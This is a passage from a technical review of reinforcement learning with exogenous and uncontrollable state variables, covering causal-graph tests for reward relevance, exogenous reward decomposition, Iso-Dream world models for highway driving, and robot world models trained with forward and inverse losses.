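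They define the groups with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A variable is reward-relevant if a path of arrows leads from it to a present or future reward. It is controllable if an arrow leads to it from the previous action. Write sʳ for the set of reward-relevant variables and Rₜ for the discounted sum of rewards from time t onwards. Their first proposition says that sʳ is a minimal set of state variables sufficient for learning a policy, and gives a statistical test for membership. A variable sᵢ belongs to the set if and only if

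sᵢ,ₜ and Rₜ are dependent, given aₜ₋₁, aₜ and sʳₜ₋₁

The variable must carry information about the return beyond what the last two actions and the previous values of the reward-relevant variables provide.

The proposition makes two assumptions about how the graph relates to the data. The *Markov* assumption is that variables separated in the graph are statistically independent. *Faithfulness* is the converse, that variables are independent only if the graph separates them. It rules out exact cancellations. For example, if rain lowered a taxi's reward by 2 points through delays and raised it by exactly 2 points through a surcharge, rain would have two causal paths to the reward and yet appear unrelated to it.

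The colour of a stoplight can pass the test while the car is still approaching, because the test uses the return and not just the present reward. The test also takes the action into account, which matters because a driver who stops at random half the time earns 1/2 on average at red and green lights alike. The colour therefore seems unrelated to the return until one compares drives on which the car took the same action.

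Liu and colleagues also prove that a model can, in principle, recover each of the four groups from images, actions and rewards, up to a one-to-one recoding of the group's contents. They further assume that the mapping from the hidden variables, including noise, to the images and returns is smooth and invertible, and that its slope varies enough from state to state. A linear mapping does not qualify because its slope is constant.

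### Judging the dispute

The two results are compatible. Under the theorem in *Denoised MDPs*, an agent can drop y only if y evolves alone, doesn't affect x and contributes additively to the reward. Liu and colleagues' examples don't meet these conditions. They point out that other drivers yield to the agent's car or block it, so the surrounding vehicles don't evolve alone. The weather doesn't respond to the car, but it can change how the car moves or how risky a manoeuvre is. These examples support Liu and colleagues' complaint that the independence the theorem assumes is too restrictive for many tasks.

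Liu and colleagues' result has the opposite weakness, because sʳ can include variables that never change the best action. The shower that takes 2 points off the reward has an arrow to the reward, and the return depends on it, so it belongs to sʳ. The sunlight from a skylight belongs for the same reason. The set is minimal for explaining the return, which makes it closer to value-sufficiency than to policy-sufficiency. If "sufficient for policy learning" means only that the agent can choose the best action, a smaller set is enough whenever some variable just adds to the reward. Keeping such a variable may still help during learning, because an agent that can see the shower can tell that the rain, and not its last action, lowered its reward.

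No test based only on the graph can determine whether the agent needs a variable. The curtain that opens with no penalty and the one that opens with a penalty of 0.4 have the same graph, with arrows from the sunlight and the curtain to the reward, and differ only in the size of the penalty. A rule based only on the arrows must therefore keep the sunlight in both cases or drop it in both. Keeping it uses some of the model's capacity on a variable that the first agent doesn't need, but dropping it reduces the second agent's reward by two-thirds. For a designer who doesn't know the exact form of the reward, IFactor's rule makes the less harmful mistake, at least as long as the additive distractors are few and simple enough for the model to represent.

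### Removing the reward but keeping the variable

Dietterich and colleagues had found another way to deal with uncontrollable rewards four years before *Denoised MDPs*. They allow y to influence x, and they allow part of the reward to depend on x, y and the action together:

p(x′, y′ | x, y, a) = p(y′ | y) · p(x′ | x, y, a)

r = r_exo(y) + r_end(x, y, a)

The subscripts stand for exogenous and endogenous, the latter meaning the part that the agent can affect. Under these conditions the optimal value of a state splits into two parts:

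V*(x, y) = V_exo(y) + V_end(x, y)

The first part belongs to a *Markov reward process*, which has states and rewards but no actions. The second belongs to a decision task whose only reward is r_end. The proof is the same induction as before, except that y may now appear in the first bracket. The agent's actions don't affect V_exo, so any policy that is optimal for the r_end task is also optimal for the original one.

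This theorem covers the sailor and the traffic light because it removes a reward but keeps the variable. The optimal policy may still depend on y, and every learner in Dietterich and colleagues' experiments observed the entire state. Wang and colleagues' condition is the special case in which neither r_end nor the motion of x depends on y, and it guarantees that the agent can stop observing y. If either does depend on y, ignoring y may still be harmless, as with the free curtain, but the guarantee no longer holds.

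Since r_end may depend on everything, requiring the reward to be a sum hardly restricts it. One can subtract any function of y from any reward and call the remainder r_end. Dietterich and colleagues' algorithms do this by fitting a linear regression that predicts the reward from the exogenous variables, then training the agent on the remainder. In the curtain example, opening the curtain lowers the reward by 0.4. Suppose the agent at first opens it on half of all mornings, whatever the weather. Its average reward is 0.3 on sunny mornings and −0.2 on dark ones. After subtracting these averages, opening and not opening are worth 0.3 and −0.3 on sunny mornings, and −0.2 and 0.2 on dark ones. The differences between opening and not opening are still 0.6 and −0.4. An agent that sees the weather therefore makes the same choices as before, and one that doesn't see it does no better than before.

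The purpose of the subtraction is to speed up learning. Dietterich and colleagues' motivating case was a mobile phone network, where the number of customers with slow connections depends heavily on how many people are using their phones. An agent that adjusts the network can't easily tell whether a good hour was due to its own action or to low demand. By a standard inequality, an agent can estimate a policy's return to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, if it averages at least

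N = Var(B) / (δ ε²)

trials, where B is the return of a single trial. Write B_exo and B_end for the two parts of the return. Removing the exogenous part lowers this number exactly when

Var(B_exo) > −2 Cov(B_exo, B_end)

The condition fails if the exogenous and endogenous parts tend to offset each other strongly. The total then varies less than the endogenous part alone, so removing the exogenous reward makes learning harder.

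Dietterich and colleagues tested the method on five days of hourly data from a network with 105 cells. The agent set the signal level at which a phone could switch to another frequency band, in a simulator built from pieces of the historical record. Q-learning with the endogenous reward converged after 165 steps. By then, Q-learning with the full reward had reached 73% of the same improvement, and it needed another 90 steps to reach the rest. They also designed a problem that violates the condition, where the variance is 0.235 on the left side and 0.388 on the right. Training on the true endogenous reward was slower there, as the theory predicts. Training on the decompositions estimated from data was still no slower than ordinary Q-learning, because the algorithms found additional exogenous state that the researchers hadn't noticed.

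In one of their smaller tests, a car commutes through a road network. A single number describes the traffic in the whole network, and it adds the same amount to the reward on every road, so it can't change the best route. A jam on one particular road could change the best route, so it would have to remain in r_end and in the car's observations. *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023), a successor to the 2018 work, also proves the decomposition for additive rewards, and its result also concerns which reward to optimize.

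### What theories of exogenous noise assume

A separate line of theoretical work studies how much data an agent needs if most of what it sees is exogenous. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent walking through a park beside a pond. The agent's position on the path is the endogenous state, and the ducks, swaying trees and changing light are exogenous. The paper's introduction describes such elements, including the weather, as entirely independent of the agent's actions and rewards.

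Their formal definition makes a weaker assumption. It splits the dynamics into an endogenous and an exogenous factor, as in the equation of Byrd and colleagues, but places no such restriction on the reward, since the formal goal is exploration without a reward. The algorithm looks for a *policy cover*, a set of policies that between them reach each state about as often as any policy can. The agent can ignore the ducks for this goal because no policy changes how they move. Policies that reach every position on the path therefore also reach every combination of position and duck arrangement as often as possible. If the endogenous part of the world is nearly deterministic, the number of samples the algorithm needs depends on the number of positions, not duck arrangements.

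The reward is specified after exploration. Efroni and colleagues note that standard methods can then use the policy cover to find a near-optimal policy for any reward function. If the reward is for photographing a duck, those methods must work from the full image. The algorithm also produces a decoder that maps each image to an endogenous state, but this state leaves out the ducks. The exploration guarantee therefore doesn't mean that the decoder's output is sufficient for every reward.

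*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) includes the missing assumption in its definition. The state consists of d variables, of which at most k are endogenous, and the reward depends only on those k and the action. This assumption is stricter than Wang and colleagues' because the exogenous variables can't affect the reward even as an added term. In return, the amount of data required grows polynomially with the number of endogenous states but only with the logarithm of d. With 100 two-valued variables there are about 10³⁰ possible states, but if only five are endogenous, those five have 32 combinations.

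A stoplight fits this framework only if it counts as one of the k endogenous variables, although the agent can't control it. The definition allows this, since it requires only that actions *potentially* affect the endogenous variables. Adding a two-valued light raises the number of endogenous states from 32 to 64, a small increase given that every good decision depends on the light. But an algorithm that identifies endogenous variables solely by testing whether actions affect them would miss the light, and the theorem would no longer apply.

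In other work, variables called "exogenous" can still matter for decisions. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) both use the example of a business managing its inventory, where stock is endogenous and customer demand is exogenous. The business can't control demand, but demand determines how much it sells and how much stock remains. In these models the exogenous state drives both the transitions and the rewards, and an agent that discarded it couldn't order more goods ahead of a busy period.

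Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, study *regret*, the reward an agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. They consider tasks in which some state variables, called exogenous, evolve independently of the agent's actions and account for most of the randomness. The leading term of their regret bound depends on the size of the exogenous part of the state and not on the size of the rest. In the 2022 theory of exogenous information, by contrast, the amount of experience needed to learn is nearly independent of the size of the exogenous part. Maran and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this dependence across the whole class of tasks. Agents therefore cannot always ignore the variables they don't control.

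## Driving among other vehicles

A driving agent can separate what it controls from what it doesn't without discarding the latter. *Iso-Dream* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a world model that represents the two kinds of motion separately and gives both to the policy. An inverse model separates them, as in the *catcher* experiment, but the policy can still use information about a vehicle whose motion doesn't help predict the agent's action. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extended the system to Iso-Dream++, in which other drivers can react to the agent's car.

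### Three branches

Both systems build on Dreamer, an agent that improves its policy on sequences of states and rewards generated by its own world model. Iso-Dream splits the state into a controllable part c and an uncontrollable part u. Like Byrd and colleagues, it assumes that the two parts evolve independently.

Each part has its own network that learns how it changes. The *action-conditioned branch* uses the agent's actions to predict c′, the next value of c, and its training includes an inverse loss on successive values of c. The *action-free branch* predicts u′ without any actions. A third branch encodes the parts of the scene that don't change.

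The inverse loss gives the model no reason to represent other vehicles, but another part of the training does. Each of the two moving branches produces a picture and a mask, M_c or M_u, which gives every pixel a weight between 0 and 1. The model combines the pictures as

image = M_c · image_c + M_u · image_u + (1 − M_c − M_u) · image_static

and the loss grows with the difference between the result and the camera image. A passing truck therefore has to appear in one of the branches. In driving, the model must also predict the reward from c and u together.

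The method separates controllable variables, c, from uncontrollable ones, u, but a designer who knows the task still has to decide whether u is relevant to decisions and should be an input to the policy. Pan and colleagues gave the policy only c for a simulated robot in front of a moving video, and both c and u for driving.

### Predicting traffic before acting

In this model u evolves without the agent's actions, so the action-free branch can predict the traffic several steps ahead before the agent has chosen anything. Many planners look ahead by trying out large numbers of action sequences, which is expensive. Iso-Dream instead computes one forecast of u and combines it with the present c by *attention*, a weighted average whose weights depend on the inputs:

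e = c + Σₖ wₖ uₜ₊ₖ, where wₖ = exp(c · uₜ₊ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(c · uₜ₊ⱼ)

The sums run over a short window that starts at the present step. If the window held only two states, with dot products of 0 and 2, their weights in the average would be 0.12 and 0.88. The policy chooses an action from e, and another network uses e to estimate the value of the present state. A truck that will soon be alongside can therefore lower that estimate and make a lane change less likely.

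The model computes the forecast from the present u, so the forecast adds no information about the traffic beyond what u already contains. An ideal policy network could work out the truck's path from its present position and speed. Rolling u forward makes learning easier because the network doesn't have to learn this prediction itself, but it doesn't recover a missing variable.

### The highway in CARLA

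Pan and colleagues tested both systems on a highway in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. On the map Town04, the agent has 1,000 time steps to drive as far as it can among 30 other moving vehicles. It receives images of 64 by 64 pixels from one camera on the roof. They took the reward from earlier work on bisimulation, a way of grouping states by their future rewards:

r = v · Δt − 0.0001 · impulse − |steer|

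Here v is the speed along the highway, Δt is 0.05 seconds, the impulse measures the force of a collision, and steer runs from −1 to 1. The first term adds up to the distance travelled in metres, so a car at 20 metres per second earns 1 point per step. A crash with an impulse of 10,000 newton-seconds subtracts only 1 point. A crash probably reduces the agent's total reward mainly by preventing it from covering more distance.

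Pan and colleagues report an average return of about 60 for Iso-Dream++ after 500,000 steps in the simulator, compared with 25 for Denoised MDP and 10 for DreamerV2, the version of Dreamer they built on. DreamerV3 and DreamerPro also did worse than Iso-Dream++. The researchers don't say how many runs this comparison used. In the 2022 experiments, which used three random seeds, Iso-Dream also beat DreamerV2 by a wide margin, along with four other methods.

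Since the penalties can only lower the return, a return of 60 means the car covered at least 60 metres on average. That is far better than the baselines but modest for an episode that can last 50 seconds.

### What the ablations leave out

An *ablation* removes or changes one component of a system to find out what it contributes. These are the ones that Pan and colleagues ran on the highway, with the one that would answer the question most directly in the last row:

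| Change to the system | Effect on the return |
|---|---|
| Policy reads the present u but no forecast | clearly lower |
| Forecast of 10 or 15 steps instead of 5 | little difference |
| Plain concatenation instead of attention | lower |
| No inverse loss | lower |
| No branch for the static background | about 15% lower |
| Policy does not read u at all | not tested |

The first row shows that forecasting the traffic helps an agent that already has information about it, but not what happens to an agent without that information. The comparison with Denoised MDP is the nearest substitute, but the gap between 25 and 60 doesn't measure the effect of ignoring traffic. Denoised MDP differs from Iso-Dream++ in its whole design, and its formal definition doesn't exclude vehicles that can collide with the car.

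DreamerV2 has no controllability filter and mixes all motion into a single state, so nothing in its design removes the other vehicles, yet it scored lowest of the three. How a model organises the information it keeps seems to matter a great deal on this task.

Pan and colleagues did remove the action-free branch in a different experiment, where the model predicted videos of a robot arm with bouncing balls added. Removing it lowered the accuracy of the predicted images over 28 frames from 19.51 to 18.51 decibels. This score measures image quality, and no agent used the predictions to make decisions.

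### When one branch absorbs everything

In some training runs, the action-conditioned branch learned nearly all the motion in the scene and the action-free branch learned almost nothing. Pan and colleagues call this *training collapse*. It can happen because the inverse loss doesn't penalise a branch for encoding the clouds as well as the car. If the background is a distractor, collapse puts it back into the policy's input. In driving, collapse leaves the agent without a separate forecast of the traffic.

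Iso-Dream already made it harder for the action-conditioned branch to model everything by itself. When the model reconstructs the current image, that branch must use a prediction it made before receiving the image, while the action-free branch can use the image itself. Even with this design, the results varied from run to run.

Iso-Dream++ tests the branches directly. During training, the program feeds several hypothetical actions into a branch from the same starting state and compares the n predictions. For the action-conditioned branch, their variance is

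Var = Σᵢ (c′ᵢ − c̄′)² / (n − 1)

where c̄′ is the average prediction. Training pushes this variance up in the action-conditioned branch and pushes the corresponding variance down in the action-free branch. Suppose that steering left puts the car at position 3 and steering right puts it at position 5. The variance is 2, so the car's position belongs in the first branch. A cloud that is at position 7 either way has a variance of 0 and contributes nothing there. The action-free branch has to receive actions for this test, but when the agent learns its policy or drives, the program gives it zeros instead.

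The repair helped most in the task where a simulated finger spins an object in front of a video, which had shown the most obvious collapse. The average score rose from 816 to 938. On the highway, Pan and colleagues attribute more of the improvement to the other addition, a model of how drivers react.

### Drivers who react

Other vehicles don't fit neatly into either the controllable or the uncontrollable category, partly because the camera sits on the agent's car, so steering shifts everything in the picture, including the traffic. Pan and colleagues accept that the image of another vehicle mixes controllable and uncontrollable motion, and their masks divide it between the two branches. On the highway, the action-conditioned branch mainly learned the mountains and trees, whose image moves with the car, and the action-free branch mainly learned the other vehicles. An agent that kept only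 the action-conditioned branch would have good information about the scenery but very little about the traffic.

The other reason is that drivers respond to the agent. When the agent's car moves into a lane, the driver behind usually brakes. The agent's control over that vehicle is partial, since the driver may refuse to yield, and it is delayed. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) puts human reaction times at around a second, which is 20 steps of 0.05 seconds.

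A one-step action test misses this kind of control. The agent's steering first moves its own car, and only the car's new position makes the other driver brake. The next state of the other vehicle therefore depends on u and c but not directly on the action, so p(u′ | u) becomes p(u′ | u, c). If the actions in the data don't depend on u, this factor is the same for every action and cancels in Bayes' rule, just as the clouds' motion did. The other vehicle's state then doesn't help the inverse model predict the action, even though the agent influences that vehicle. The variance test of Iso-Dream++ also covers only one step, so it misses this influence too. An inverse model that spans a second or more could use the other driver's braking to help infer the action, but the position of the agent's own car will often provide the same information.

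Iso-Dream++ models the reaction with a *dependency gate*. A small network takes c and u as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the number is at least 0.5, the gate opens and the model uses both c and u to predict u′. Otherwise it uses only u. Only the first step of each forecast can use the gate, because the later positions of the agent's car depend on actions not yet chosen. If each step lasts 0.05 seconds, a five-step forecast covers only a quarter of a second, much less than a human driver's reaction time.

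In the example drives that Pan and colleagues show, the agent without the gate stays behind the vehicle in front when traffic is dense, while the agent with the gate overtakes. An agent that predicts nobody will brake for it will judge many gaps too small and drive too cautiously. The opposite error, predicting that everybody will yield, would be dangerous. CARLA's other drivers are programs, so how they respond to a cut-in is weak evidence of how people would respond.

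The assumption that other vehicles are unaffected by the agent's actions is most reasonable over short periods. Zhang and colleagues use it for roughly the first second after the agent changes its action, when other drivers have hardly had time to respond. The assumption suits an emergency stop better than a merge into heavy traffic.

### Rain on the camera and rain on the road

Whether weather matters in a driving experiment depends partly on the simulator. According to the documentation of Scenic, a language for describing simulated scenes, clouds, rain and puddles in CARLA affect only the colour camera, and wind doesn't affect the car's physics. A car therefore needs the same distance to stop in a CARLA rainstorm as in sunshine, unless the experimenter changes the tyres' grip separately. The bisimulation work behind the highway reward likewise treats weather as changing the images but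 not the car's motion or the reward, and under those conditions weather is a distractor.

In Iso-Dream++, Pan and colleagues trained the action-free branch on daytime driving and reused it at night, and the agent learned better than one trained from scratch. The images looked different at night, but the other vehicles moved in the same way.

On a real road, water and snow also reduce grip. A car at speed v needs a distance of at least v² / (2μg) to stop, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. *SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that calculates μ from the road surface and the depth of water on it. It uses 1.1 for dry asphalt and 0.86 for the same asphalt under half a millimetre of water. *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges* (2025), which trains agents to keep their lane in snow, uses 0.6. At 20 metres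 per second, these values give stopping distances of about 19, 24 and 34 metres. If a vehicle has stopped 30 metres ahead, the best action therefore depends on the weather, since braking is enough on the wet road but the driver also has to steer on the snowy one.

Zhu and colleagues compared a policy trained partly on wet roads and given readings of the water depth and road surface with a policy that had neither. On the moderately wet road, both reached their destination in about 78% of cases, but the policy without weather information came closer to crashing. For each car, the researchers recorded the highest deceleration it would have needed to avoid a neighbour, calculated as v² / (2d) for a closing speed v and a gap d. The average was 27.8 metres per second squared for the policy with weather information and 58.7 for the other.

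This evidence is weaker than the ratio suggests. Tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.86 can brake at only about 8.4 metres per second squared, so a few extremely close approaches probably dominate both averages. The policy with weather information also did better on dry asphalt (37.1 versus 50.2). Because the two policies differed in both training and inputs, the comparison can't isolate the value of observing the weather. Zhu and colleagues describe the unchanged success rate as a negative result, and they haven't checked their friction model against measured braking.

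Weather that affects only what the camera sees can also matter for decisions, if it hides something the agent must react to. In *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, snow sometimes covers the road markings. Fog at the junction can hide an approaching vehicle. An encoder that removes the fog from its description may fail to distinguish a road that is visibly empty from one where fog could be hiding a vehicle. The best action is to go in the first case and probably to wait in the second.

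### Newer models of traffic

Recent driving models mostly treat other road users as something to predict. *Dream to Drive with Predictive Individual World Model* (2025) measures what the prediction is worth at junctions without traffic lights. The agent takes the place of one vehicle in a recording of real traffic and chooses between four speeds. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever it does, so they are uncontrollable in the strict sense and still decide when it is safe to go. These are the success rates, averaged over three training runs:

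| World model | 8 dense scenes | 156 unseen scenes |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, with one state for the whole scene | 40% | 56% |
| Separate branches for the vehicles | 50% | 61% |
| Separate branches, plus interactions and predicted paths | 85% | 75% |

Every agent in the table received the positions and headings of nearby vehicles, so the improvement comes from representing and predicting them better. Forecasts of 2 seconds worked best. Shorter ones did not capture what the other drivers intended, and those of 3.5 seconds or more were too inaccurate. An agent that picked its speed at random always crashed in the dense scenes but succeeded 42% of the time in the unseen scenes, so many of the unseen scenes hardly required a reaction.

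Recorded traffic becomes unrealistic once the agent departs from what the original driver did. Seo, Seo and colleagues (2026) point out in *BirdDreams* that vehicles on fixed paths can't brake when the agent cuts in. Their model generates the camera's view together with a simple view from above, and in its videos a following vehicle can slow down after a cut-in. Human judges rated its vehicles' behaviour as more realistic than that of vehicles in videos from a model that generated only the camera's view.

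*ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first estimates how nearby vehicles will move in response to a planned manoeuvre, then generates a video to match. Removing the first stage raised the estimated collision rate in the videos from 0.26% to 0.45%, and for lane changes from 0.48% to 0.90%. It also slightly improved a standard image-quality score, so realistic images don't guarantee realistic traffic. Fewer collisions don't guarantee it either, since a model in which every vehicle always yields might produce none.

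They also used the videos as extra training data for a separate driving program. Its score on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving, rose from 83.8 to 85.1, while videos from an older model brought no improvement. But the vehicles in NAVSIM don't react to the program under test, so the gain doesn't show that the program would cope better with drivers who react to it.

A real recording contains the outcome of only one action, so it can't show how other drivers would have reacted to a different one. If a driver waited at a junction, for example, the recording doesn't show what the approaching car would have done had the driver gone. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the same CARLA scenes several times with different actions, while the other vehicles followed a fixed script. Given only the moments before a car emerged from a side street, two existing world models often generated plausible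 videos in which the car never appeared. This shows that a model can omit a road user even when no filter has removed it.

All these driving results come from simulators, recorded traffic or generated video. A real car has to react to crossing traffic for the same reason as the car at the junction, but we don't know how many more crashes it would have with a controllability-based abstraction. Even in the CARLA simulator, Pan and colleagues didn't test an agent whose policy ignored the traffic.

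## Robot world models trained to recover the agent's actions

Iso-Dream++ uses an inverse loss to separate the car from the traffic and gives both to the policy. Two robot world models from 2026 depend more heavily on that loss. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, the loss largely determines what enters the representation. Byrd and colleagues' CF-JEPA uses it to isolate the controllable part and plans with that part alone. Both learn from recorded images and actions without rewards, so the data don't show which uncontrollable variables will matter in a later task.

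### The forward and inverse losses

*Sensorimotor World Models* trains an encoder, a forward model g and an inverse model h together. If z is the vector that the encoder makes from an image, the losses are

L_fwd = ‖g(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

L_inv = ‖h(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖²

L = L_fwd + λ L_inv

The weight λ sets how much the inverse loss counts.

Training with the forward loss alone can lead to *collapse*, where the encoder gives every image the same vector. This is a trivial solution because the encoder produces both the forward model's input and its target.

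The inverse loss penalizes collapse. Suppose a robot moves left (−1) or right (+1) with equal probability. After a collapse, h receives the same input whichever way the robot moved. Its best prediction is the average action, 0, which gives a squared error of 1 every time. The average error can fall below 1 only if the two vectors contain some information about the action.

The test used a "dot world", where each action moves a coloured dot on a white canvas of 64 by 64 pixels. With the inverse loss switched off (λ = 0), the encoder gave every dot position almost the same vector. With it switched on, the vectors varied in only two of their 64 dimensions, and those two formed an almost square map of the canvas.

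*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) prevents collapse in a different way. It keeps the forward loss but replaces the inverse loss with SIGReg, a penalty that pushes the vectors towards a Gaussian distribution spread evenly in all directions. Unlike the inverse loss, SIGReg doesn't favour variables that the agent controls, so comparing the two is useful.

### The dot that disappears

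The researchers then added more dots and changed which ones the actions moved. They counted the dimensions in which the vectors varied appreciably:

| Dots on the canvas | Dimensions in use |
|---|---|
| Two dots that the agent moves separately | 4 |
| Two dots that the agent can only move together | 2 |
| One controlled dot and one that moves at random | 2 |
| Two separate dots, one joined pair and one random dot | 6 |

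The random dot appears in every image of the last two tests, but the representation leaves it out. Both losses contribute to this. Suppose the encoder records the dot's position, multiplied by a scale s. If the dot's moves have variance σ², even the best possible forward model can't predict them, which adds s²σ² to its error. The inverse loss doesn't change, because the dot's position is independent of the action. The total loss is therefore lowest at s = 0.

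In another test, a triangle moved and rotated on the canvas. When the actions controlled both its position and its rotation, a decoder could redraw it sharply from the frozen vectors. When the actions controlled only its position and it rotated at random, the decoder drew a round blur in the right place. Both cases used the same kind of scene and differed only in the available actions.

### A moving obstacle

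The random dot could instead be a cart that crosses a robot's workspace. The robot fails its task if it hits the cart, so the cart matters for its decisions. In the terms of *CausalDreamer*, the cart is uncontrollable but reward-relevant. Neither loss includes a penalty for collisions. If the cart moves erratically, recording it adds s²σ² to the forward loss, just as for the dot. If it runs steadily along a rail, σ² is close to zero, so recording it adds almost nothing to the forward loss, but it doesn't reduce either loss.

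That may seem to contradict Rakelly and colleagues, who proved that the forward objective is sufficient and that inverse information is not. But their forward objective is not the same as L_fwd. It can be written as a difference between two entropies:

J_fwd = H(Zₜ₊₁) − H(Zₜ₊₁ | Zₜ, Aₜ)

The first term rewards a representation for varying, and the second penalises variation that the model can't predict. Recording a cart on a rail increases the first term and hardly affects the second, so this objective favours recording it. L_fwd has a counterpart to the second term only, so it penalises unpredictable variables without rewarding predictable ones.

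The exception is a cart that can push or block the robot. The robot's next position then depends on the cart, so representing the cart improves the forward prediction. This helps only if the recordings show the cart pushing or blocking the robot, which they won't if a touch ends the recording at once or if the operators always kept the robot clear.

An encoder that omits the cart would also mislead the planner. The planner tries out many action sequences in the forward model and prefers those whose predicted final vector ẑ is closest to the vector of a goal image:

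C = ‖ẑ − z_goal‖²

A path through the cart has the same cost C as a path around it to the same place. This is a prediction from the paper's equations, as the paper didn't test planning with a moving obstacle. The paper acknowledges that its encoder can't capture velocity because it receives one image at a time. Even if the encoder recorded the cart's position, it couldn't distinguish an approaching cart from a departing one.

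Other methods for finding controllable variables would also miss uncontrollable ones that matter. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2026) compares what follows each action with what follows doing nothing. The cart moves the same way in both cases, so the comparison doesn't single it out. An inverse loss is less risky when added to a training method that already has to account for the whole observation. For example, *ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains language-model agents to infer their actions, predict the full text of the next observation, and earn rewards.

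### Planning scores and the angle of a block

Ivashkov and colleagues tested planning on four simulated tasks:

- In TwoRoom, a dot has to pass through a doorway into another room.
- In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to take up a given pose.
- In Push-T, a small disc has to push a T-shaped block into place.
- In OGBench-Cube, a robot gripper has to move a cube.

The goal image came from 25 steps later in the same recording, and the agent had 50 steps to reach it. *Sensorimotor World Models* reports that the model with the inverse loss succeeded about as often as SIGReg on the first three tasks. On OGBench-Cube, it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 59% for SIGReg.

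That gap is less impressive than it looks. Boylan and Hokamp (2026), in *No Gaussian Required*, point out that random actions succeed 48% of the time on the cube task under this protocol, because many trials start almost at the goal. Byrd and colleagues later found that the success rate didn't change when they hid the whole scene or turned the camera away from the robot. The commands in this task specify the gripper's movement directly, so the planner needs a good representation of the goal but hardly needs the current image. A high score is therefore little evidence that the model tracks what is happening around the robot.

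The researchers also trained linear models, called probes, to read physical quantities from the frozen vectors. They measured accuracy by R², the share of a quantity's variation that the probe explains. On Push-T, the probes recovered the disc's position slightly better with the inverse loss than with SIGReg (0.993 against 0.954), but they recovered the block's orientation much worse (0.664 against 0.931).

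The agent can turn the block only by touching it, so every action moves the disc but the block often stays still. The block's orientation is therefore little help in recovering the action, even though it determines where the disc should push. This is a milder form of what happened to the random dot. Boylan and Hokamp, who describe the orientation as weakly controlled, found the same weakness in their own version of the method, with an R² of 0.508 for orientation compared with 0.791 for SIGReg. The model with the inverse loss also planned less well on Push-T, succeeding in 85.5% of trials compared with 93.2%.

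The orientation isn't entirely lost. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, a small neural network recovered it with an R² of 0.882, compared with 0.987 for SIGReg, so much of the information remains in a form that a linear probe can't recover. Probe scores also predict planning success only imperfectly. One of the other training methods that Boylan and Hokamp tried had a higher probe score for orientation, 0.655, but succeeded in only 62.5% of trials.

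The inverse loss did well when the agent could move everything that mattered. In a harder scene, one arm had to handle a drawer, a window, buttons and a cube. Boylan and Hokamp's version of the inverse loss succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 58% for SIGReg and 52% for random actions in a single run. A variant that picks the true action from a set of alternatives reached 80%.

### When the scenery predicts the action

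Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their model may discard information needed for tasks that depend on things its training actions don't affect. They consider this "a feature rather than a bug". That is reasonable for a robot that works alone among objects that stay put. It is harder to defend for a model trained without rewards so that it can serve many later tasks, since some of those tasks may depend on objects the robot doesn't control, such as a cart.

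They also mention the opposite problem, that the encoder may keep an uncontrollable distractor. This may happen if the policy that collected the data was biased, so that the distractor is correlated with the actions. Suppose operators move a robot arm mostly left (−1) towards one bench during the morning shift and mostly right (+1) towards another during the afternoon shift, so the direction matches the shift in 90% of steps. A window makes the afternoon images brighter. The brightness has no effect on the arm, but it helps to predict the action.

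If a shelf hides the arm, the best guess without the brightness is 0 and the squared error is 1. With the brightness, the best guesses are −0.8 and +0.8, and the average squared error is 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 1.8² = 0.36. If the arm is hidden half the time and visible otherwise, recording the brightness lowers the average error from 0.5 to 0.18. The forward loss adds little penalty for recording it, because the light barely changes from one image to the next. If the arm is always visible, the brightness is redundant, like the crossing vehicle in the careful driver's recordings.

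A biased policy can also lead the model to keep useful information. If the operators stopped the arm whenever a cart approached, the cart would help predict the action when the arm's motion was hard to see. An inverse loss cannot distinguish the cart from the sunlight.

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) describe the distractors in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* as "action-correlated", but their procedure doesn't produce such a bias and so doesn't test this. They first trained expert agents with direct access to the state and no distractors. They added the distractors only afterwards, when they turned the experts' recordings into images with background videos, a shaking camera and changes in the agent's colour. The distractors therefore can't have influenced the experts' choices the way the shift influenced the operators'.

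One set of experiments examined learning from videos that have no record of the actions. An inverse model compresses the change between two images into a code, and a forward model uses the code and the first image to predict the second. Researchers hope that the code will correspond to the action, but information about a moving background also helps to predict the next image, and in these experiments the code included it. Supplying the true actions for just 2.5% of the data improved average performance about fourfold.

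For comparison, Nikulin and colleagues trained an ordinary inverse model on true actions. A decoder could not reconstruct the background videos or the agent's colour from this model's representation, which agrees with the dot-world result in much richer images. But when both models had the same few labels, the inverse model predicted actions less accurately on new background videos than their latent-action model did, so an encoder that has learned to drop one set of distractors may not drop another.

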